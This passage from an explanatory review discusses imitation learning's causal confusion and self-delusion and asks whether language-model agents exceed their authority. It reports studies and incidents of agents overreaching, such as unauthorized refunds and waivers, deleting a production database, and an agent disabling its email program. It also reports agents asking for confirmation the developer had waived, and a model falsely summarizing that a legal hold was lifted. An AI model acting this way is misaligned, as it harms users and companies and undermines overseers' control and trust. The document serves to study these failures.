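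The second observation improved the clones' scores on five of the six robots. To keep this benefit without the copying, Wen and colleagues added an adversary, a second network trained to predict the previous action from the clone's internal features, and trained the clone to make those predictions fail. The adversary also receives the correct current action, so the clone loses only information about the past that doesn't help it choose the current action.

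The full method raised the walking robot's reward from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the demonstrator. On Hopper, a version that relied on the adversary alone was about ten times worse than an ordinary clone at predicting the demonstrator's next action, yet it earned more than twice the clone's reward. The method required the researchers to know in advance which shortcut to remove, and it produced no significant improvement when the input consisted of images.

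### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues agree that models trained by imitation rely too much on past actions, but they dispute the causal explanation. They attribute the problem to covariate shift, a difference between the mix of situations the model meets in training and in use. The shift comes from feedback, since each action affects what the model sees next. If a car brakes by mistake, its next input shows that it has just braked, so it brakes again.

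Small errors can grow quickly in this way. Suppose a car has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step. If it always recovers at once, it will be wrong on one step in 100 on average. If it never recovers, it will be wrong on about 37 of the first 100 steps and 114 of the first 200. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps.

De Haan and colleagues called the previous state and action a confounder because they influence both what the demonstrator sees and what she does. Spencer and colleagues reply that the model could observe all the relevant variables in those experiments, so nothing was confounded in the strict sense. A clone with unlimited data covering every situation, and enough flexibility to represent the demonstrator's policy, would learn the right behavior. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly states that cloning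 can match the demonstrator if there are no unobserved confounders and the input is rich enough, for example because it includes every observed cause of her action.

To support their view, Spencer and colleagues trained ordinary clones on seven standard control tasks, using 25 demonstrations for each. Most came close to the demonstrator's score. On Hopper, for example, the clone scored 3,258 and the demonstrator scored 3,554. They also repeated de Haan and colleagues' experiments with better optimization and different kinds of model, and report reasonable results. These repeats are more relevant, because the standard control tasks don't include a planted cue.

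If Spencer and colleagues are right, a clone should stop relying on the misleading input once it has enough varied data and a suitable model, even if the input is still there. The causal account predicts that removing the input will help without any new demonstrations. Both accounts can be true of the same failure. In de Haan and colleagues' own tests, some clones that received the previous action as input caught up after many more demonstrations.

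Whether more data helps depends largely on whether the data cover every situation. If the dashboard light came on at every recorded stop and never otherwise, a million more recordings of the same kind wouldn't show what the driver does when the bulb fails. Spencer and colleagues also accept that when context is truly hidden from the clone, it stays poor even with unlimited data. The refund clone is an example.

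Recent work on robots gives Spencer and colleagues some support. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained two-armed robots on four tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers without opening the same one twice. The table shows the robots' success rates.

| Task | Current images only | Images from the past as well | Current images and key moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer search | 11.1% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
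| Two handfuls of marshmallows | 40.0% | 25.0% | 65.0% |
| Mug replacement | 0.0% | 5.0% | 60.0% |
| Stacking puzzle | 6.5% | 21.0% | 56.0% |

Adding past images made the robots worse at two of the tasks. In the marshmallow task, a robot would sometimes make the motion of dropping marshmallows into the bowl with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration. Mark and colleagues attribute the decline to demonstrations that cover too few of the possible image histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and skilled operators rarely produce the ones that a less skilled robot does.

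In a simulated task where the robot entered a seven-digit code, the researchers also trained the network to report how many buttons it had pressed. The network became more accurate on new demonstrations, but on the robot's own attempts its accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate from 56% to 19%. The network had learned to count from cues that existed only in the demonstrations.

Their solution, in the last column of the table, replaces the full history with a few key moments, such as the opening of a drawer, which a separate vision-language model picks out. On the mug task, the first additional demonstrations made a robot with the full history worse, but with enough of them it did as well as the robot with key moments. Spencer and colleagues would predict this eventual improvement.

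In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a case where hiding an input worked better than including it. They trained a small module to correct a large robot model. Whenever a human operator took over, the module learned the difference between the operator's action and the one the large model had intended. If the module receives the intended action as an input, it can learn to subtract it. This cancels the large model's contribution, so the module must learn the operator's whole action from scratch. In a small simulated test of placing a thermal pad, the large model succeeded 57.5% of the time on its own. Adding the module lowered this to 40.0% when it received the intended action and raised it to 95.0% when it didn't.

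Guo and colleagues argue that no amount of data removes this shortcut. But their proof shows only that the module faces the same task as a clone starting from scratch. A large module with many corrections might still succeed at that task. Their module was small and had few corrections, which fits Spencer and colleagues' explanation.

### Showing the model what mattered

Another approach is to collect evidence of the demonstrator's reasons along with her actions. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) used an eye tracker to record where people looked while playing 15 Atari games. During training, they penalized the network when it responded most strongly to parts of the image other than those the player had looked at. They used the gaze data only in training, so the finished network doesn't need an eye tracker.

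Their study also repeats the earlier Atari test with human demonstrators. Showing the previous action on the screen lowered the ordinary clone's score in all 15 games. In Demon Attack, for example, the score fell from 734 to 263. With that cue present, gaze training improved on ordinary cloning by an average of 27.1%, but in 11 of the games the gaze-trained model still scored below an ordinary clone that had never seen the cue. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method isn't designed for the copycat problem. Gaze shows where a player looked, but the misleading information in a history is spread over time.

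Demonstrators can also state their reasons. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that learns to fetch a coffee cup. In every demonstration, the cup stands beside a bowl. When they tried existing methods, the robot could learn to focus on the bowl and then fail when someone removed it. In their method, the teacher attaches markers to the objects that matter and describes them in words, and training filters out the rest of the scene.

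If the demonstrator can't explain her actions, developers may be able to vary the conditions in which she acts. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) randomize the starting state of each demonstration. They then test which inputs depend on the same features of that state as any of the expert's actions, and hide the other inputs from the model. Under their assumptions, this never hides a true cause of the expert's actions, and it requires neither expert queries nor rewards. The method requires control over the starting conditions and an expert who isn't fooled by the misleading cue.

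These methods are still needed even with large-scale pretraining. *What Matters, When?* (2026) describes visual robustness as an unresolved problem even for pretrained models that combine vision, language and action, because irrelevant objects in view can still affect their actions.

### An illustration: the approval note

None of these experiments involved permission, but a model could make the same mistake about it. Suppose the company from the refund example now requires a manager to decide on every refund above $100. The manager enters her decision in an approval log, with her name, the ticket number and the amount. An employee then writes "approved" in the ticket's notes and pays the customer.

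The company trains a model on 1,000 of these tickets, including the log and the notes. Managers approved 300 of the refunds, and those tickets all have a log entry, a note and a payment. The other 700 have none of these. A model could learn to pay when the log contains a matching decision, or when the notes say "approved". Both rules fit every ticket, so they give the same training loss. The second is easier to learn because it depends on one word instead of a match between several fields.

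Later, an employee approves a customer's change of address and writes "approved" in the notes. The customer also has an open request for a $400 refund, and the model pays it. The model has overreached because no manager has decided on the refund, even though it would have made no mistakes on the company's old tickets. Unlike the original refund clone, it had the information it needed, because the log showed no approval for the refund.

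Another 10,000 tickets from the same procedure wouldn't help, because the note and the log entry would still always appear together. The company could add the word "approved" to some tickets that no manager has decided on and record what its employees do with them, much like switching on the brake light by hand. It could also hide the notes from the model, like the covered dashboard, but the model would then lose any other information in them that employees had good reason to use.

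Trial runs would work only if the company measured the right thing. A score based on customer satisfaction could favor the model that pays whenever it sees the word "approved", because customers like getting refunds. To select the model that checks the log, the company would have to penalize every payment that no manager had authorized, even when the customer deserved the money.

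## Why can a model take its own action as proof of permission?

In the approval-note example, a word an employee wrote misled the model. When a model handles several requests in one conversation, its own earlier replies can also mislead it. In the training transcripts, an employee's first refund is good evidence that she had permission, so it helps predict what she did next. When the model issues a refund, the transcript looks the same, but the refund isn't evidence that anyone had permission.

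The model treats its own action as evidence about hidden context, as though the informed demonstrator had chosen that action. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*.

### The prize and the frog

The paper's smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize inside and the other with a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where it is always opens the right one. A model learns from recordings that show which box she opened and what was in it, but not what she knew.

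The model predicts her well. Before she acts, it gives each box a probability of 50%. Once she opens box 1, it predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. This is always correct, because she would have opened box 2 if the prize had been there.

Now the model chooses instead of the expert. It has no information about where the prize is, so it reasonably picks a box at random. Suppose it picks box 1. If it then updates as it did when the expert was choosing, it will assign a probability of 100% to the prize being in box 1, although the true probability is still 50%. It would have done the same for box 2 if it had picked that one.

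### Seeing and doing

The "do" notation from the brake-light example, called the do-operator, distinguishes the two situations. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a farmer's sprinkler, whose use depends on the time of year. Someone who finds the sprinkler running can infer something about the season, but someone who switches it on can't. Both can expect the pavement to be slippery.

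Using a value as ordinary evidence is called conditioning, and setting it from outside is called intervening. An intervention is informative about its effects but not about its usual causes. In the box example, let θ be the box with the prize, a the box opened and o what was inside. The probability of θ after taking the evidence into account, known as the posterior, depends on who chose a:

| Who chose the box | Posterior for θ, before rescaling to add up to one |
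|---|---|
| The expert (conditioning) | P(θ\|a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a\|θ) × P(o\|θ, a) |
| The model (intervening) | P(θ\|do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o\|θ, a) |

Both formulas contain the starting probability P(θ) and a term for how well θ explains the contents of the box. The first also contains P(a|θ), the probability that the expert would have opened box a if the prize were in box θ. This term belongs only when the expert chose the box, not when the model did. With the second formula, the model can still learn from what it finds. If it opens box 1 and sees a frog, the second formula puts the prize in box 2. The first formula gives zero for both boxes, because the expert never finds a frog.

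Behavior cloning on complete recordings teaches the first formula. The training loss rewards the model for predicting the expert's next action from everything before it, including her earlier actions, which are evidence of what she knew. More recordings bring the model closer to this formula, so they don't correct the error. Ortega and colleagues point out that the error remains no matter how much data the model has or how flexible it is. This distinguishes self-delusion from the causal confusion that Spencer and colleagues expect more varied data to fix.

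### The five-armed bandit

Ortega and colleagues also compared the two formulas on a five-armed bandit, a standard test in which an agent repeatedly chooses among five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The researchers used these probabilities to imitate the expert without knowing the best arm, running each formula three times for 20 rounds.

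With conditioning, two of the three runs settled on a wrong arm. One of them pulled the same arm in 19 of the 20 rounds, although that arm paid out only five times, and never tried the best arm. With interventions, all three runs explored more widely at first and chose the best arm in at least four of the last five rounds.

Three runs are very few, but the probabilities explain the pattern. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm when it is the best one as when another arm is. With conditioning, each pull therefore multiplies the odds that the pulled arm is best, rather than any one other arm, by six. A loss divides those odds by three, because the best arm loses 25% of the time and any other arm loses 75% of the time. A losing pull therefore doubles the odds with conditioning, but divides them by three with interventions.

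### A refund followed by a waiver

The refund desk works in the same way. At the start of a conversation, the model's estimate that the writer has authority is 60%, the share of tickets that authorized staff handled. Authorized staff grant a refund 90% of the time and the others 5%. If the model issues a refund and then conditions on it, the estimate becomes

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 96%

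Suppose the same customer now asks the company to waive a late fee. Authorized staff do this 80% of the time and others 5%. The model has no permission to do it. After conditioning on its own refund, the model waives the fee with 77% probability. If it treats the refund as an intervention, the estimate stays at 60% and it waives the fee with 50% probability.

The correct probability that the model has authority is zero. The 50% reflects the mix of people who wrote the transcripts. Treating the refund as an intervention stops the model from counting it as evidence of authority, but doesn't change that mix. If the model had started with the information that it lacked authority, its estimate would have been zero, and would have stayed there even if it had conditioned on a mistaken refund.

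The first action can also push the estimate down. If the model samples its actions from the clone's probabilities, conditioning has these results:

| Model's first action | Share of conversations | Estimate that the writer has authority | Probability of a waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 56% | 96% | 77% |
| Decline | 6% | 100% | 80% |
| Escalate | 38% | 0% | 5% |
| Average | | 60% | 50% |

Conditioning here gives the same average probability of a waiver as intervening does, but it concentrates the waivers in conversations where the model has already overreached. Some customers therefore get both a refund and a waiver that nobody authorized. If the company always takes the most likely action, the total number of waivers rises, because the model starts every conversation with a refund and then waives every fee.

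### Latching

Repeating an early choice in this way is called latching. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied latching over much longer runs of the bandit. In their version, each episode has one correct arm. The demonstrator knows which one it is but sometimes pulls another by mistake. Each pull produces a "correct" or "incorrect" signal, which is sometimes wrong.

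They compared an off-policy learner, which relies only on the demonstrator's recordings, with an on-policy learner, which takes account of having chosen its own actions. Both read the full history h of actions and signals, and they differ only in how they estimate the hidden context c, here the correct arm:

- Off-policy: p(c|h) ∝ p(c) × Π<sub>i</sub> π<sup>E</sup>(a<sub>i</sub>|c, s<sub>i</sub>) × T(s<sub>i+1</sub>|s<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i</sub>, c)
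- On-policy: p(c|h) ∝ p(c) × Π<sub>i</sub> T(s<sub>i+1</sub>|s<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i</sub>, c)

The symbol Π means the product of the terms for all the steps. T is the probability of what the learner observes next, and π<sup>E</sup> is the probability that the demonstrator would have taken the recorded action. These formulas extend the two box formulas to many steps.

In tests with five arms and 2,000 steps, averaged over 100 trials per setting, the on-policy learner matched the demonstrator wherever the signal carried any information. The off-policy learner matched her in some settings and failed completely in others, and a slight change in the reliability of the demonstrator or the signal could switch it between success and failure. When it failed, it picked a random arm on the first step and kept pulling it, so it was right in only one episode in five.

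The formulas show why the boundary is so sharp. Suppose the demonstrator pulls the correct arm 90% of the time and each other arm 2.5% of the time. Each pull then multiplies the off-policy learner's odds on that arm by 36. If the signal is wrong 10% of the time, an "incorrect" signal divides the odds by 9, so they still grow fourfold. If it is wrong 1% of the time, an "incorrect" signal divides them by 99, so they shrink to about a third. These factors compound over hundreds of pulls, so the learner becomes nearly certain that the arm is correct in the first case and that it is incorrect in the second.

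A less reliable demonstrator can therefore be safer to copy, because her actions are weaker evidence. Swamy and colleagues found that the off-policy learner tolerated a wider range of signal errors when the demonstrator made more mistakes.

In both bandit studies, the researchers calculated the probabilities exactly instead of training a network, so neither poor training nor a shortage of data can explain the failures. Swamy and colleagues also trained networks to control two simulated robots. One had to run at a target speed that the demonstrator knew, while the imitator was told only whether it was above or below that speed. The other received its target speed after 200 steps. Giving the ordinary clones the last five steps of history lowered their scores on both robots. The same history caused no sharp decline in the scores of models trained with DAgger, in which an expert labels situations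 the model has reached.

These results fit the theory but don't show that self-delusion caused them. The comparison covered only four training runs, and a clone may also repeat its last action because consecutive actions in the recordings are similar, as in the copycat problem.

### When history reveals the context

Swamy and colleagues also worked out when an imitator can eventually match a better-informed demonstrator. The context has to stay the same for the whole episode or leave lasting traces, and different contexts must eventually produce distinguishable observations. The demonstrator must be able to recover from the imitator's early mistakes with limited loss. The imitator must also be able to represent a policy whose errors disappear as the history grows.

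When these conditions hold, an on-policy learner's average performance over a very long episode approaches the demonstrator's. The guarantee for off-policy learners is much weaker because it adds up all the errors from the start of the episode. Swamy and colleagues proved that in some problems the loss is as large as this weaker guarantee allows.

Authority at the refund desk doesn't meet the condition about observations, because a refund goes through and the customer is pleased whether or not the company has authorized it. T is the same for both values of c and cancels out, so an on-policy learner's estimate stays at 60% however many refunds it issues. The same happens in the bandit when the signal is wrong exactly half the time. Swamy and colleagues found that no method can learn the correct arm in that case.

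Experimenting is also less acceptable with permissions than with slot machines. A wrong pull in the bandit uses up one round but helps locate the right arm, whereas a model that issues a refund to find out whether it may do so has already overreached.

### Can rich observations solve the problem?

Ortega and colleagues accept that self-delusion will often be negligible in practice. If the observations reveal the hidden context, the model has little to infer from its own actions, and both formulas give nearly the same answer. In the box example, a glass lid would reveal it. A language model may likewise have a long document or a detailed instruction that shows what the writer of the training text would have known.

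This reply is convincing for many missing facts. If the model wrongly guesses that a parcel went missing, the tracking page will probably correct it. But the observation has to outweigh the evidence the model takes from its own actions. Suppose the model has issued a refund and then sees a notice that is ten times as common on junior employees' tickets as on senior employees'. If the model treats the refund as an intervention, its estimate of authority falls from 60% to 13%. If it conditions on the refund as evidence, the estimate falls only from 96% to 73%, and the model still waives the next fee 60% of the time.

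The model may never get such a notice about authority, because tickets often leave out who was allowed to do what. But if the payment software rejects any refund above the employee's limit, the rich-observation reply applies to permission too.

A clue about authority also has to be true of the model, not just of the person whose work it copies. If the company runs the model through a senior employee's account, every screen will show that employee's name and job title, so the model will see many clues that wrongly suggest it has the employee's authority.

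### Predictive models used as agents

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) extended the theory in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* and tested it on small trained networks. They define the size of a delusion as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities, given the hidden state, and the probabilities from a model that can't see that state. Like Ortega and colleagues, they argue that neither a larger model nor more data of the same kind will remove the delusion.

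One test uses a padlock with 15 switches, each of which must be in the right position. The first ten positions are the same in every game, and the last five change. The experts always know the full code, so they open the lock in at most 15 moves. A model trained on their games can learn the first ten positions but has to guess the others. It also learns from these games that a flipped switch is in the right position, so it expects the lock to open after its own guesses.

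Further training on the model's own games, labeled as failures when the lock stayed shut, reduced its measured delusion from 1.3863 to 0.1773. Its accuracy hardly changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%. The training corrected the model's predictions of what would happen, but could not teach it a code that changes every time.

Douglas and colleagues also describe a related problem, the model's uncertainty about what kind of agent is acting. Suppose players choose a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time, and anything else loses. If the recorded players choose at random, two-thirds of the winners will have started with a heart. A model that copies the winners' first moves will therefore usually start with a heart, although it could win every time with diamonds. It chooses as if a random player were going to make its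 later moves. Uncertainty about whose behavior it is continuing can therefore make a model too cautious, as it does here, instead of leading it to overreach.

For language models, they give the example of a question about who wrote a research paper. The model doesn't know and happens to generate "Maxwell". The name is now part of the text it reads, and in human writing a named author is usually correct, so the model continues as if Maxwell had written the paper. Ortega and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a fast-food assistant says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction that the menu has tacos instead, and then goes back to cheeseburgers when asked again.

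A false statement about permission could have the same effect. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) found in *The Agent Knew* that customer-service agents made such a statement before 26% of 227 forbidden changes and before none of 667 allowed ones, but this doesn't show that the statements led to the changes.

### Repetition in current language models

In several recent experiments, language models repeated themselves in ways that resemble latching. In 69.8% of tasks in *DeLoop* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B proposed a tool call that it had already executed. The figure was 71.3% when software refused the repeated calls and returned the earlier results. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) describes a two-armed bandit in which GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek almost always tried the same arm first, and early wins led them to persist with it. This did not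 reduce their reward when the two arms were equally good.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a bandit history of random choices, with one action repeated up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it tended to stick with the best action it had tried so far, leaving others unexplored. The researchers connect the smaller model's behavior to the copycat problem and suspect that supervised pre-training causes it.

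Removing older rounds from a model's history can improve its performance. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, argue that agents imitate their own earlier replies as if they were worked examples. Across eight tasks, Qwen3-8B scored an average of 64.9 when it could see only the last six rounds and 54.4 when it could see them all. The difference was much smaller for GPT-4o-mini, which scored 66.0 and 64.6. Cutting the history also removes other material, so the scores alone don't show that the model's own replies caused the difference.

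Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this more directly by changing only the earlier replies in a task where models had to look up numbers and keep a running total over many turns. The more of these replies the researchers replaced with wrong answers, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even those with more than 200 billion parameters. But Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering didn't refer back to the earlier answers in their reasoning, and they were unaffected even when all of those answers were wrong.

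In all of these tests, the models could have found the right answer, or learned it by trying, without any hidden knowledge. The results show that a model's earlier output can distort its later choices, but not that the model inferred anything from that output about what an informed demonstrator knew.

### One correct release, then a forbidden one

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on decisions about permission in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*. They gave 13 open-weight models lists of ten requests, such as deleting files or issuing refunds. One request on each list was restricted, for example a refund above the approval limit that no manager had approved. Earlier in the list was either an ordinary request or a look-alike, which had the same kind of restriction, but someone with authority had lifted it. The model should allow the look-alike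 but never the restricted request.

| Model | Wrong releases after an ordinary item | Wrong releases after a look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.5% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Wrong releases increased in all 13 models, though in two of them, including Seed-OSS-36B, chance could explain the increase. To test whether the models were following their own actions, the researchers edited the record so that a model appeared to have skipped the look-alike. The model then became more likely to skip the restricted item too. The same edit to an ordinary item had about a fifth of the effect.

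Most of the models the researchers questioned also described the forbidden item as allowed just before they released it. After deleting a file that was still under a legal hold, one model wrote in its summary that the legal department had released the hold. In another test, the researchers changed the record to show someone else handling the look-alike, which removed the effect in six of seven models. The models' own actions therefore influenced them more than another person's did. Under the do-operator, a model's own action should never count for more than an informed colleague's.

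This is close to taking an action as proof of permission, but it isn't self-delusion in Ortega and colleagues' sense, because no information was hidden from the models. Each item's record showed whether the restriction still applied, but the models failed to use it. When the researchers wrote the status next to every item, the effect shrank by at least 87% in every model they tested.

The main tests ran with extended reasoning turned off, which could have made the models more susceptible, given what Sinha and colleagues found. But Tian and colleagues also tested four models with reasoning on, in simulated customer service for a phone company. After correctly lifting one suspension, all four were more likely to lift a similar one that the rules said must stay in place. The researchers didn't vary how the models were trained, so their results can't show whether imitating people caused the behavior.

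## Do language-model agents exceed their authority, and is imitation the cause?

Several studies have measured how often language-model agents exceed their authority, both in tests and in ordinary use. Most examined finished models without varying their training. They therefore give good evidence that agents overreach, but much weaker evidence about whether agents learned to do so by copying people.

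### How often agents overreach in tests

The most detailed measurements come from AuthorizationBench, the test environment in which Zhang and colleagues write each case as an authorization contract. They collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions from news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They then expanded these into 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure. The pressure might be a vague instruction, an expired instruction in the agent's memory, or an approved procedure that takes longer than a forbidden shortcut. An agent can complete every task without overreaching.

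The researchers ran each of four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. The agents overreached in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate for individual combinations ranged from 10.5% for one with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3.

Agents that completed the task overreached in 19.1% of runs, about as often as agents in general. Others overreached without completing the task. In one task, a user asked for this quarter's target figure from the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched folders outside the workspace, read a private finance file and then ran out of steps.

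Zhang and colleagues also compared overreach under different conditions:

| Conditions compared | Overreach in the first | Overreach in the second | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign pressure / malicious injection | 23.5% | 17.6% | 87 matched pairs of tasks |
| No direct harm / direct harm | 20.8% | 17.9% | 91 matched pairs of tasks |
| Low / high reasoning effort | 19.3% | 19.1% | Same tasks at both settings |
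| Principal not consulted / consulted | 21.6% | 14.0% | Agents chose whether to ask |

Agents overreached more often under ordinary pressures than under malicious injections, which are text planted by an attacker, such as a forged approval. Much of the overreach would therefore continue even with defenses against attackers. Chance could explain the small difference between harmful and harmless overreach. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach models to avoid harm more than to stay within an assignment.

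More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Its effect ranged from -5.9 to +5.6 percentage points across individual combinations of model and harness, and none of these changes was statistically reliable.

The last row of the table shows only a correlation, because the agents themselves decided when to ask. An agent may ask more readily when the limit of its authority is easy to notice, and it might have respected such a limit without asking. The researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and area of work, but this doesn't rule out that possibility. To find out whether asking reduces overreach, they would have to make agents ask in randomly chosen runs and not in others.

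The simulated user also followed a script to refuse every forbidden action an agent proposed, but real people are more permissive. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Some participants set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. In this group, the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, 133 of them after it asked and a participant approved.

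Yan counts these actions as overreach because they fell outside the original request, but a principal who knowingly approves an action has usually authorized it. An agent can therefore avoid overreach by asking for approval first, even if it then takes the same action.

The 19.2% figure does not estimate how often agents overreach in everyday work, because every task includes some pressure to overreach, which probably raises the rate. But the judges checked only for the forbidden actions listed in each contract, so they could have missed others. The judging appears reliable, since a human reviewer agreed with the automated judge about overreach in 97 of 100 runs.

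### Overreach in ordinary use

Studying records of real work avoids artificial tasks but misses any overreach that nobody noticed. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. They used a language model to find episodes where a developer objected to something the agent had done, and kept the 16,118 episodes that the transcripts supported.

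In 10.2% of these episodes, the agent went beyond the request, for example by changing code when the developer had only asked a question. In 38.3%, it broke an explicit constraint. Some of these violations were serious, such as unauthorized changes to cloud infrastructure that put users' data at risk. In others, the agent was too cautious, for example asking for confirmation after the developer had told it not to. The percentages are shares of recorded problems, not of sessions, and one episode could count toward both.

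In most episodes, developers lost only time and trust. Eleven caused damage that was hard to reverse, and most of those involved an agent crossing an explicit limit, for instance by finalizing a software release without confirmation. Tang and colleagues warn against treating the low damage as evidence that the agents are safe. When a transcript showed a fix, the agent had usually made it only after the developer objected.

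Incident databases contain more severe cases. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 incidents from two public collections and found a "boundary violation" in 261. Their category is broader than overreach and includes an image generator that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. But many cases fit the narrower definition. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database despite instructions to make no changes. These collections depend on what people report, so their counts don't show how common such failures are.

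In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents for two weeks with their own email accounts, a shared chat server and unrestricted command-line access. Twenty researchers tried to make them fail. In eleven case studies, the failures included obeying people who were not the agent's owner, disclosing sensitive information and taking destructive actions. One agent disabled its own email program in a conflict over keeping information confidential.

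This study shows that such failures can happen, but it wasn't designed to measure how often. The agents also resisted some attempts, including a request to help with email spoofing. Shapira and colleagues were surprised that the agents rarely worked independently and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions. An agent can therefore tend to overreach even if it often asks for more guidance than its owner wants to give.

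*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) summarizes a report from Anthropic, which found that users of its coding tool accepted about 93% of permission requests. Anthropic then built an automatic reviewer to make many of these decisions. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 overeager actions in a test set, and outside testers measured a miss rate as high as 81%. None of these figures measures how often agents try to exceed their authority.

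### The case for imitation

The most direct argument that imitation causes overreach comes from a practitioner, not a study. The website tianpan.co describes a customer-service chatbot that a company has fine-tuned on a year of its support team's transcripts. The chatbot offers goodwill credits it has no authority to grant. It also tells customers it has escalated their cases to a second-tier queue, but it has no access to such a queue, so nobody follows up. Policy averaging would produce this behavior if staff who could grant credits and escalate cases wrote most of the transcripts.

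A company could easily miss the problem if it scores replies by how closely they resemble good staff replies. An unauthorized credit will score well because staff gave such credits. The post recommends testing the chatbot on requests it should decline under company policy, and checking whether it has any means of keeping each promise it makes.

The post doesn't compare the model before and after fine-tuning, so the unauthorized offers could have another source. A general-purpose model has already been trained on a great deal of customer-service language, and might promise an escalation even without training on this company's transcripts. That would still be a kind of imitation, but removing the company's transcripts wouldn't prevent it.

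The post also applies its argument to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the 2024 case about the invented bereavement-fare policy. It interprets the chatbot's confident, sympathetic answer as typical of a model trained on support transcripts, but gives no evidence of how the chatbot was trained. A model can also invent a policy without copying anyone who had the authority to set one. The case is relevant to who must honor a chatbot's promise, but it doesn't prove that cloning produced the promise.

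Wang, Zhu and colleagues' collection includes a similar case. A support agent for the coding tool Cursor, which signed its replies "Sam", told customers that a login problem resulted from a single-device policy that didn't exist. Customers took the reply as an official statement, and some reportedly canceled their subscriptions. The agent spoke with the apparent authority of a company representative, but again the account doesn't establish where it learned to do so.

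### Rewards for finishing the task

Reinforcement learning could produce the same behavior without any misleading demonstrations. Suppose the refund company gives its model a reward of 1 for closing a ticket and 0 for passing it to someone else. Granting a refund closes the ticket, so it earns the reward. Even if junior staff wrote every transcript, the model would start by granting refunds 5% of the time, and training would reinforce those refunds until the model granted them every time.

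Tang and colleagues suggest that something like this may be happening with coding agents. Automated tests can check whether code works, but it is harder to check whether an agent respected a developer's wishes. Rewards may therefore favor working code and finished tasks. Between February 2025 and April 2026, problems of all kinds became less frequent, but constraint violations made up a growing share of them. This fits their explanation, although the models, users and kinds of work also changed.

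Tu and Tu tested whether a different reward could reduce overreach. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 1,500 tasks involving a command line or other software tools. For each task, they defined how much authority the agent needed on six dimensions, including changing data, reading secrets and affecting systems outside the test environment. The reward increased when the agent completed the task or correctly escalated it to a person, and decreased when the agent used more authority than it needed.

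Across 500 new tasks, each run several times, the share of runs in which the agent exceeded its authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. The training included no supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. Task completion also improved, so the agent did not reduce overreach simply by doing less.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can change how much authority a model uses, but it doesn't show that rewards caused the original overreach. The main comparison is between the model before and after training, so it combines the effect of the penalty with the effect of practice on similar tasks. Tu and Tu reported these results for the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, that run completed 97.6% without breaking any of the rules, compared with about 86% for each of the others.

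### Vague instructions

An agent may also overreach because its principal hasn't made the limits clear. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OverAct*, describe this as a choice under uncertainty. Let θ be the probability that a request requires a particular tool. Leaving out a tool that the user needs has cost c<sup>−</sup>, and using one that the user doesn't need has cost c<sup>+</sup>. An agent that minimizes its expected cost uses the tool when

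θ > c<sup>+</sup> / (c<sup>−</sup> + c<sup>+</sup>)

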